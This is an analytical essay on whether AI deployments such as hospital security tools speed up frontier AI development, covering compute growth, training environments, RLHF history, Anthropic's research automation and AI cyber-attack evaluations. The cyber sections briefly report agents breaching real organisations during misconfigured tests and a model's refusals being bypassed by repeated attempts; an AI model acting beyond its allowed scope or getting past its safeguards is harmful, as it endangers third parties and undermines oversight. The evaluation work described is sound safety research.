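The economist Li Gan uses the same relationship in reverse in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), where a laboratory's compute also quadruples each year. If the laboratory starts its research a year late, it has four times as much compute, so it can repeat the original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half.

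Fourfold growth matches Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic's spending on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. The table also includes twofold growth, in case chips, power or money become harder to get.

| Yearly growth in compute | 0.1% more | 1% more | 5% more | 10% more |
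|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 13 hours | 5.2 days | 26 days | 50 days |
| 3.3-fold | 7 hours | 3.0 days | 15 days | 29 days |
| Fourfold | 6 hours | 2.6 days | 13 days | 25 days |

Each extra percent is worth more days when growth is slow, because the developer would otherwise have waited longer to get it.

If the hospital network pays Anthropic $2 million a year and all of it goes to extra compute, that adds 0.005% to the roughly $40 billion Anthropic now spends each year on compute and infrastructure. With compute growing fourfold a year, Anthropic would reach any given level 19 minutes sooner. If each dollar of revenue also brings in $1.17 of new capital that is spent on compute, the gain is about 41 minutes. Both figures are probably too high for the frontier as a whole, because Anthropic may be outbidding another frontier developer for the chips.

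In early 2023, two commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* made a similar calculation about ChatGPT. One thought ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, when total AI investment was perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion. The other guessed that an increase of that size, 2% to 5%, would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. If compute grows fourfold a year, the formula gives 5 to 13 days for a permanent 2% to 5% increase in compute.

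The agreement is mild support at best, because the estimate in the comments was an educated guess. The person who proposed the $10 billion figure also thought this money would do three to five times as much harm as average AI investment, because more of it would go directly to AGI. Multiplying the 5 to 13 days accordingly gives roughly two weeks to two months. The other person guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, so even if these guesses are several times too low, deploying AI in a single hospital network would bring AGI forward by far less than a day.

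### From compute to capability

The formula gives the date when a given amount of compute arrives. Whether better models arrive equally early depends on what else improves them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies the connection between compute and model capability using the time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%.

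In Whitfill and colleagues' theory, a model's time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and developers improve algorithms by running experiments on more compute. Because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the theory implies that halving growth in compute would also halve growth in time horizons. As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stayed roughly the same. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as they predicted, but they don't consider two model families decisive evidence.

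If compute is the only input that limits research, 1% more compute eventually brings the corresponding capability forward by the full 2.6 days. This figure does not account for the time it takes to turn new chips into a finished model.

If algorithms instead improve at a rate that doesn't depend on compute, extra compute matters less. In most of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three to ten each year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in compute, this is equivalent to compute growing 12-fold to 40-fold a year. An extra 1% of compute then moves the frontier forward by 1 to 1.5 days.

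Extra compute also takes time to produce results. Gan models the 18 months in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts at nearly everything. In this model, having 1% more compute from the start shortens the period by only about 1.7 days, because the extra research has only 18 months to accumulate. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, but these weak returns also reduce what the normal growth in compute achieves, so a given percentage increase in compute still saves a similar amount of time.

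Speeding up AI development by a day now might bring later progress forward by less than a day. In the discussion of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a commenter guessed that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring the final date forward by only half a year, because the rest of the process, such as expanding compute, training people and building products, can't speed up as much. Another commenter, from the research group AI Impacts, described unpublished data on past technologies in which a large advance didn't seem to slow later progress. That would suggest developers keep the time they gain, though the dataset was small and the group had done no rigorous statistics.

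The estimate also leaves out data and methods that pass from applications to general models, and the reactions of rival companies and governments. A purchase that brings in very little money could still have a larger effect in one of those ways.

### Do small pushes grow?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* warns that a small early advance can grow large because AI progress compounds. Its graph shows two rising curves, one meant to be slightly ahead of the other, that reach a dangerous level at very different dates. Readers pointed out that the higher curve started with a large lead, equal to a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe, which explains why it reached that level much earlier.

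If progress grows exponentially, a jump that puts the frontier three days ahead leaves it three days ahead later, even though the difference in capability grows. The same is true of faster-than-exponential growth if the speed of progress depends only on the current level. One of the essay's authors replied that an extra $2 billion compounding at 20% a year would become much more than $2 billion after ten years. It would become about $12 billion, but if all AI investment also grew at 20%, the extra money would remain the same share of the total, and the shift in days wouldn't change.

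A push that changes the growth rate matters more than one that shifts capabilities once. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper on METR's measure, estimates when AI will be able to complete tasks that take a person a month. Halving the time horizon once would delay that date by 0.6 years, whereas making horizons take twice as long to double would delay it by 4.8 years. Similarly, when Whitfill and colleagues replaced the historical growth in compute with OpenAI's projection, in which growth slows after about 2028, the date for one-month tasks moved from 2029 to 2033. Both papers extrapolate older trends, so the dates themselves matter less than the size of the differences between scenarios.

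Revenue could affect the growth rate if better models earn more money, the money buys more compute, and the compute produces still better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this loop already operates within AI companies. They also roughly calculate that AI's contribution to AI research could sustain an acceleration without more compute or researchers only if each one-point rise on Epoch's index of AI capabilities made that research at least 15% more productive. The recent figure is about 9%, though it appears to be rising. This calculation leaves out the revenue loop, which they expect to be slower, so it can't rule out that sales to hospitals and other customers help keep growth fast.

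### A thousand hospitals

The aggregation objection is that effects too small to notice from one buyer can be large when all buyers are counted together. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* applies it to safety researchers: if each of them dismissed their own small acceleration, these would soon add up. The same applies to hospitals. If one network's $2 million moves the frontier forward by 19 minutes, a thousand such networks would spend $2 billion, or 5% of Anthropic's compute budget, and move it forward by about 13 days.

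The thousand networks also get a thousand times as much protection, so the objection doesn't show that the purchases are a bad idea. If each purchase does more good than harm, so do all of them together, unless the harm grows faster than the benefit. But the objection does show that it is wrong to round the 19 minutes down to zero. A hospital has a reason to round down, since it receives much of the protection itself while any danger from faster AI falls on everybody.

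However, the combined effect of many deployments may not be proportional to their number. When many buyers compete for a fixed supply of chips, prices rise and each purchase adds less compute. On the other hand, a thousand contracts might convince lenders that the whole health sector will adopt AI, which no single contract could do. Hype, which Forethought considers negligible for one peripheral tool, could then become the largest part of the effect.

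A government planning a national programme decides for many buyers at once, so it should count the programme's whole effect. If the programme added $4 billion a year to Anthropic's compute budget, the 10% increase would equal about 25 days of growth at a fourfold annual rate. That figure should exclude spending by hospitals that would have bought the tools anyway and spending that only moves from one frontier developer to another.

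For the economy as a whole, it matters more whether customers keep frontier compute growing at its present speed. Suppose compute would grow fourfold a year with widespread adoption and only twofold without it. With widespread adoption, the frontier would reach sixteen times its original compute in two years instead of four. Hospitals would account for only a small part of that effect, since most of the revenue comes from software and office work. But a national programme that persuaded investors to keep financing fourfold growth could bring the frontier forward by much more than 25 days.

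## How skills, data and methods pass from applications to frontier models

The 19-minute estimate for one hospital network covers only the effect of its spending. The network's engineers will also produce corrections, tests and know-how. Whether these improve a general model depends on who gets them and whether they are useful outside hospitals.

### Practice tasks for models

Developers do much of their training in environments, which are simulated workplaces. A model attempts a task, the attempt is graded by a program or against a marking guide, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. An environment for a model that finds security flaws might contain an old version of booking software with a known hole. The grader runs the model's attack to see whether it gets in, then installs the model's patch and runs the attack again. Where no program can check the answer, an expert can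 write the task and the marking guide. A doctor, for example, might describe a case and list the points a good answer must contain.

Security work probably improves general models more than medical work does. A model that learns to trace a fault through forty unfamiliar files has probably learned something about software in general, including the software that trains models. Practice at reading one hospital's referral letters should help much less with other tasks. Programs can also grade security work far more cheaply than doctors can grade medical work.

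Only developers with access to a training environment can train models on it. A hospital that builds one and keeps it private doesn't help developers, whereas a supplier that sells the same environment to several developers helps them all. Contracts and patient privacy laws can prevent a transfer, as can the expense of turning messy hospital work into a task that can be clearly graded.

This is a problem for Forethought, because specialised training data and tests are the parts of its advice most likely to improve general models too. Better interfaces and easier procurement would get the same tools into use while giving developers much less to train on.

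### What developers learn from their users

A developer can train on customers' conversations, or it can study them to find out where its model fails. Business contracts commonly rule out training unless the customer agrees. Studying conversations is easier to do without exposing anyone's data. Anthropic used a privacy-preserving method to analyse about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, from about 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. Its Economic Index report found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Researchers can use a finding like that to decide what to work on next, even if no customer's text enters the training data.

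Usage data mostly helps the company that runs the model, because rivals can't see it. Data from one hospital network would add little to hundreds of thousands of coding sessions, though the network's old software might reveal some unusual failures.

### Whether hard tests speed up what they measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. Critics suspect that hard public benchmarks speed up progress on the abilities they measure, because researchers get a clear target, companies get a number to advertise, and anyone can train on similar problems. Forethought's advice relies on much the same mechanism, and if tests speed up forecasting tools, they probably speed up general models too.

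People who write capability tests defend them by saying that somebody has to know when a model becomes able to break into a hospital's computers. They can also make the tests harder to train on by keeping the problems private. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* criticises METR's time-horizon chart but notes that METR left most of its test problems unpublished for this reason. The chart still spread widely on social media and reached the Financial Times, so a test can add to excitement about AI even if no developer trains on it.

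Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how models learn to score highly on a new benchmark almost as soon as it appears, and then somebody writes a harder one. Either side can claim this as evidence, because the benchmark may have attracted the effort or the models may have been about to pass it anyway. Comparing scores on published and unpublished problems of the same kind would help. If scores rise much faster on the published ones, developers are mostly learning the test, and general ability is improving less than it seems. If both rise together, the benchmark may have sped up the whole skill or made no difference.

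A related dispute concerns experiments that deliberately produce dangerous behaviour to study it. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a commenter argued that the most realistic examples of such behaviour would need the same sources of ability as a truly dangerous system, so making them would advance capabilities. Hobbhahn and Räuker compare speeding up AI to test safety techniques on stronger models with gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to learn about them. This seems a fair objection to building a stronger model for that purpose, but most capability tests only need access to an existing model.

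### Training methods and secrecy

A new training method can spread further than data because any competent laboratory may be able to copy it from a few published pages. Hobbhahn and Räuker point out that people who work with the largest models solve problems that others haven't met yet, such as how to set up clusters of chips efficiently. Even if the details stay secret, competitors may benefit from learning that something is possible. Hobbhahn and Räuker quote the open research group EleutherAI as claiming that over 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release came the moment OpenAI published the paper.

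Companies now publish less. When METR investigated how fast Anthropic's research was moving in autumn 2026, Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said that explaining exactly what was speeding up its research was commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

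If Anthropic's engineers discover a better training method while improving a hospital tool, they can use it on the next Claude straight away. Rivals have to wait for a leak, hire somebody who knows the method, or work it out themselves, though this may not take long. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the best open-weight model only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills, although the open-weight model's developer may have used different methods.

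### The case of feedback training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train ChatGPT, is the best-known example of safety work that had commercial uses. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He recalls that before then, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements. He wanted to show that the basic version worked and get people working on its flaws, because more ambitious safety methods also depended on such judgements.

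Christiano's "wild" guess is that he was among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, but not among the top ten. He thinks he sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days (0.3% of three years is about three days). He doesn't think the loss was large, partly because so few people were working to reduce AI risk in 2018 that a week's delay would have gained little.

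He also argues in his post that avoiding RLHF would at best create an "overhang", an unused improvement that developers could later apply all at once to a stronger model. A commenter replied that it would be better still if everyone then agreed not to rush ahead. Such an agreement would be better, but one researcher can't bring it about by holding back a method.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Christiano posted this, thought the harm was much greater. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and blamed ChatGPT for starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He also doubted that others were about to do the same work, because Anthropic was the only other capabilities lab that had built its own RLHF system by the time ChatGPT came out. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

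Much of their disagreement was about whether ordinary supervised training, in which a model imitates good examples, would have produced nearly as good a chatbot. Christiano thought it would have. The most direct evidence came from two OpenAI models released before ChatGPT. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that reviewers rated highest, and used RLHF for text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. One user had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 and found it unimpressive, but thought on the day ChatGPT came out that it was clearly better at dialogue. Another commenter credited ChatGPT's free and convenient chat window.

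The comparison is inconclusive because the second model may have started from different data. The first model also already used human ratings, so the difference between the two understates what human feedback contributed. Habryka seems right that usable chatbots mattered a great deal for investment, but it is less clear that building them required this method.

RLHF spread widely because it improved almost any use of a language model, OpenAI described it publicly, and it arrived when developers had capable models that were awkward to use. Few methods from hospital software are likely to meet all those conditions, though a general technique for checking the patches a model writes might come close to meeting them.

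### From protein predictors to coding agents

Nobody has measured how much each kind of application contributes to general models, so the order below is a judgement based on what each produces.

| Application | What could improve a general model | Likely return |
|---|---|---|
| Protein predictor | Some engineering experience | Very small |
| Hospital triage | Expert-written cases, if the contract allows their use | Small |
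| Forecasting tool | Questions with checkable answers, often months later | Small to moderate |
| Flaw-finder | Programming tasks that a computer can grade | Moderate to large |
| Coding agent | Similar tasks, plus direct work on the next model | Largest |

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape a protein folds into from its sequence of amino acids. It learned from structures that biologists had determined in laboratories. It can't write a program, and its predictions contain nothing about how to build AI. Methods mostly passed from general AI research to AlphaFold. For example, AlphaFold 2 used attention, a technique that researchers first developed for translating languages. The project's main contributions to general AI were probably skilled staff and publicity.

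But "AI for science" covers much more than models like this. A drug company that asks Claude to plan experiments and write analysis code is using a general agent, and the tasks and corrections from that work could belong near the bottom of the table.

### How much of Anthropic's research Claude does

Anthropic's staff use coding agents to build the next Claude, so better coding agents can directly speed up frontier research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, according to Fortune (2026).

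In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leading", it does most of the task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

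To produce these figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains. Claude was therefore grading its own contribution. The method may also miss work that leaves no written trace, such as decisions researchers make in conversation.

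Even if the grades are right, the share of research that Claude does is different from the speed of the research. In a July note, METR (2026) tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for a researcher's total output. One of its models is the standard Cobb-Douglas formula from economics, in which

output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before they had AI. If β is one half and other work stays the same, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the output. All of METR's models gave more than double.

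METR assumed that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. If Claude takes twice as many lines to do the same job, useful code has only quadrupled, and the formula gives a doubling. People also have to check Claude's code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because they came from quick Slack polls and because one person's gain differs from the whole company's. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing. Such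 answers can also mislead because people may use AI to speed through extra tasks they would otherwise have skipped, so METR's own survey of AI users, also published in May, asked about speed and value separately (METR, 2026).

### A doubled pace, and who is responsible for it

METR's autumn investigation of the models themselves lasted 11 weeks and covered internal data, unreleased models and about 15 staff interviews. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the report's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate was that the pace of progress had doubled, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old pace.

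Research has sped up considerably, but by far less than eight or twelve times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed how uncertain that figure was.

The measured doubling could be an overestimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Other changes played a large part in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic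 withheld so much of the evidence. But METR saw the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

If METR's central figures are right, Anthropic makes almost eleven months of extra progress in a year at 1.9 times the old pace, and AI accounts for between eight and nine of those months. The revenue from a thousand hospital networks would advance the frontier by about 13 days.

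However, most of those eight or nine months shouldn't count against selective acceleration. Anthropic would use Claude on its own research even if no hospital bought it, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic hadn't released the models behind the recent gains. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has also been doubling about every month recently.

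The effect is much harder to dismiss when a programme pays to improve the coding agent itself than when a hospital buys the finished tool. A government might, for example, fund thousands of training tasks in which Claude repairs old software. If those tasks made Anthropic's research 1% faster for a year, an invented but modest figure, Anthropic would gain nearly four days of progress. That is about as much as the revenue from 280 hospital networks would add.

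### People move in both directions

People who change jobs bring their new employer knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which experiments failed, and this knowledge usually doesn't reach the rest of the industry. Confidentiality agreements protect some secrets, but California, where many frontier developers are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that bar people from joining a competitor. RLHF spread partly in this way. Dario Amodei worked on it with Christiano at OpenAI and later left to help found Anthropic.

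Application companies can prepare engineers for jobs at frontier developers, particularly when the engineers already do the same kind of work. An engineer who spent three years adapting AI to hospital records would bring a frontier developer useful experience with difficult customers, but little that improves model training. Someone who built the flaw-finder's practice environments would be much more valuable to the developer.

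Applied AI projects can also hire people away from frontier research, but it is hard to tell how often this happens. Epoch AI archives Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings daily and keeps figures on AI companies' staff numbers. Postings show which skills a company wants, and staff numbers show whether it is growing, but neither shows how many people moved from model training to medicine or the other way.

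Christiano guessed that his own work, as one of the hundred most influential people in AI, sped up its development by a few days over three years. Losing such a person to a hospital project might therefore delay it by a similar amount. The delay would probably be smaller now, because the field has grown and developers can afford to hire a replacement. An ordinary engineer's move would matter far less. But a few senior researchers moving in either direction could still affect frontier development more than the money from many hospitals.

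IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes giving companies incentives to move compute and talent out of automated AI research if that research crosses a threshold for severe risk. Companies could move them into running models for users and developing new applications, among other permitted uses. The policy would slow the frontier only if the new applications contributed less to frontier progress than the researchers had, so its effect would depend heavily on whether the researchers went to work on hospital scheduling or on a better coding agent.

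## When defensive tools also help attackers

Criminals can also gain the capabilities that carry over from applications to frontier models. For example, they could attack a hospital network using the tool built to find its security flaws.

### Repairing a flaw or exploiting it

Defenders and attackers do much the same work to find a software flaw. A defender must then write, test and release a patch and wait for everyone who runs the software to install it, while an attacker only has to find someone who hasn't installed it yet.

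Once a hospital installs a patch for a flaw, attackers can no longer use that flaw against it, and a single patch can protect thousands of hospitals. But attackers can choose their targets. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, points out that defenders have to secure everything they own, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. He also worries about cost, because the best AI results increasingly depend on running a model for a long time. A hospital may not be able to afford that for all its software, while a criminal can pay to search one promising part. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, quotes Drew Breunig's blunter claim that defenders must spend more on discovering flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them.

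Breunig's rule seems too pessimistic for popular software. Mozilla can search the Firefox browser's code once on behalf of everyone who uses it. The rule fits a small supplier of hospital software much better, because such a company has few customers to share the cost.

Timing matters at least as much as money. Defenders may get a strong flaw-finding tool before attackers get an equally good one. If defenders need longer than this head start to find a flaw, write a patch and install it, attackers can exploit the flaw until the patch is in place.

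In a hypothetical example, a hospital that needs nine months to install patches and has a six-month head start on attackers is exposed for three months. If it installs patches two months faster, the exposure falls to one month. If the flaw-finding tool is developed two months sooner but attackers also get their version two months sooner, the exposure still lasts three months and starts earlier, when the hospital has had less time to prepare. Selective acceleration therefore helps much more reliably when it speeds up repairs than when it speeds up the underlying hacking ability.

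### How well the 2026 models attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Its most realistic tests are "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which a model must carry out a long series of steps. One range has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

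By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and it also finished a second range that no earlier model had finished. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI also measures time horizons for cyber tasks, much as METR does for software, using an 80% success rate. In February it estimated that these horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend by a wide margin. AISI can't determine how wide, because the models solved nearly all of its longest tasks and only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

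Nobody was defending the simulated networks. The models started with access to them and were not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, and leaves open whether it could attack well-defended ones. A hospital with old software and few security staff may resemble the test networks more than a bank does. Agents in cyber tests also reached real systems in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

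Sceptics reply that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports. This counts against the most alarming predictions. But OpenAI runs GPT-5.5 on its own computers, where it can watch for misuse and ban customers, so the lack of a catastrophe is weaker evidence about a model that criminals can run in private.

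### What defenders did with early access

Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview before anyone else. OpenAI also staged access to GPT-6 Astra in September. It reserved the model's full hacking skills for a small group of testers, while the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

Within a month, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Anthropic later extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

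Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws while testing Mythos Preview on version 150 of Firefox. Earlier in the year, Opus 4.6 had found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). Some of the 271 may have been in newly written code, but the first search evidently missed many that a stronger model could find. Defenders who have searched their code with this year's model will therefore want next year's too, and so will attackers. That gives developers a steady market for better hacking models, which is probably the most direct way a defensive tool could feed the race for more capable AI.

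Progress has been much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97, or 6%, according to figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629, or 12%, according to Anthropic (2026). Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they couldn't write patches fast enough.

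Many more flaws still need human review. Claude models had produced nearly 38,000 candidate flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed 94% as real, although that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws to maintainers, along with another 3,225 candidates that no outside firm had checked.

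In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier criticized the May figures, complaining that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about that, staged access gave defenders less of a head start than Anthropic claims, because attackers could already use models that were just as good.

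Anthropic has since published more of its records, and they don't entirely match its claims. Nearly five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixed flaws in the detailed ledger, while the dashboard showed 421. Garrity, who works for a security company, also compared severity ratings for a set of flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. AI has clearly found thousands of real flaws, but the number of dangerous ones may be little more than half what Claude's ratings suggest.

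### Whether four to seven months is long enough

Staged access works only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere, and the most likely source is an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models with earlier closed ones. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On the 32-step cyber range, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

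AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it didn't try hard to get their best performance. Their safeguards hardly interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusal. The open models also cost less to run, with a full-length attempt at a range costing about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

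Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would give attackers an equivalent model between 7 August and 7 November. The lag may be longer this time. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. In a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Chinese model Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing and beat GLM-5.2, but was far behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

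The other half of the comparison is how long repairs take.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models match a closed model's cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Maintainers patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview found | 2 weeks on average |
| Customary secrecy if no patch appears | 90 days from discovery |
| Customary secrecy after an early patch, so that users can install it | about 45 days |
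| Epic's estimate of the time left to finish its repairs | about 6 weeks |

By custom, a flaw patched in two weeks becomes public about two months after its discovery, well within a four-month head start. If the patch takes almost 90 days, the flaw becomes public after about four and a half months, when that head start is already over.

The two-week average understates how long repairs take, because it presumably covers only the flaws that maintainers had patched by May and so leaves out the slowest repairs. Even if all 629 patches known in November had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, around 60% of those flaws would still have had no patch more than five months later. The true share could be lower, since Anthropic later found that many of its reports were duplicates and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. It could also be higher, because many of the 629 patches must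 have gone to flaws reported after May.

These figures don't cover what happens after a patch is released, and Anthropic notes that a release doesn't guarantee that many users have installed it. Firefox normally updates itself, so its users probably get most of the benefit within weeks. Companies that fix their own code can be quick too. Anthropic reports that customers of its Claude Security tool, using a weaker model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. Hospitals are slower, because they depend on outside suppliers and can rarely switch systems off. Four to seven months is probably long enough to patch browsers and the systems of large technology companies, but too short for many hospital systems.

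The head start is even shorter for anyone who gets the tool late. A hospital network that gained access to a Mythos model in August, when Anthropic extended access to corporate security teams, had three months of the head start left if the lag was seven months and almost none if it was four. Earlier access would have protected hospitals sooner without making any model more capable.

The kind of tool a programme pays for also matters. If the hospital network uses a model that runs on Anthropic's computers, criminals gain almost nothing from the purchase. If a government instead pays for an open-weight flaw-finder so that poor hospitals can use it cheaply, criminals get it on the same day and *L* is zero. One advantage of an open model is that a hospital could run it without sending any data to the developer. But a developer can't withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it, so before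 the release, the hospitals would need to be ready to install patches.

### Whether rivals hurry to match an announced defence

Announcing a defensive capability could lead to earlier attacks if it prompts a rival to build the same thing. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a public contest between programs that found and repaired software flaws automatically. Withers writes that Chinese government-backed programmes to find and exploit flaws automatically were "seemingly inspired" by it, and that dozens are reportedly under way. If so, a contest about defence also encouraged work on attack. But Withers is tentative about the link, and China had good reasons to automate hacking even without the contest.

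The 2026 models don't seem to have been a reaction to Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 reached a similar level in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and no company can train a frontier model in a few weeks. DeepSeek V4-Pro also appeared too early to be a reaction, about five months after the November model it matched. The lag of Chinese models began to shrink before their developers had heard of Mythos, although we would also expect it to shrink if those developers were hurrying.

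Defensive and commercial responses are easier to find. Anthropic says its project spurred many other organisations to search their own code with models that were already commercially available. Google advertised the hospital flaw that its new model had found. But a government that sped up a secret hacking programme wouldn't tell anyone, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that announcements are harmless.

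### The record of civilian nuclear assistance

Governments have argued about a similar problem with nuclear aid since the 1950s. A country that helps another build reactors or train nuclear scientists also teaches it some of what it needs to make a bomb. Political scientists have decades of data on the outcomes of such aid, which makes it the best-studied parallel.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) collected more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the chances. He supported the statistics with short case studies of India and Pakistan, and concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance doesn't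 exist.

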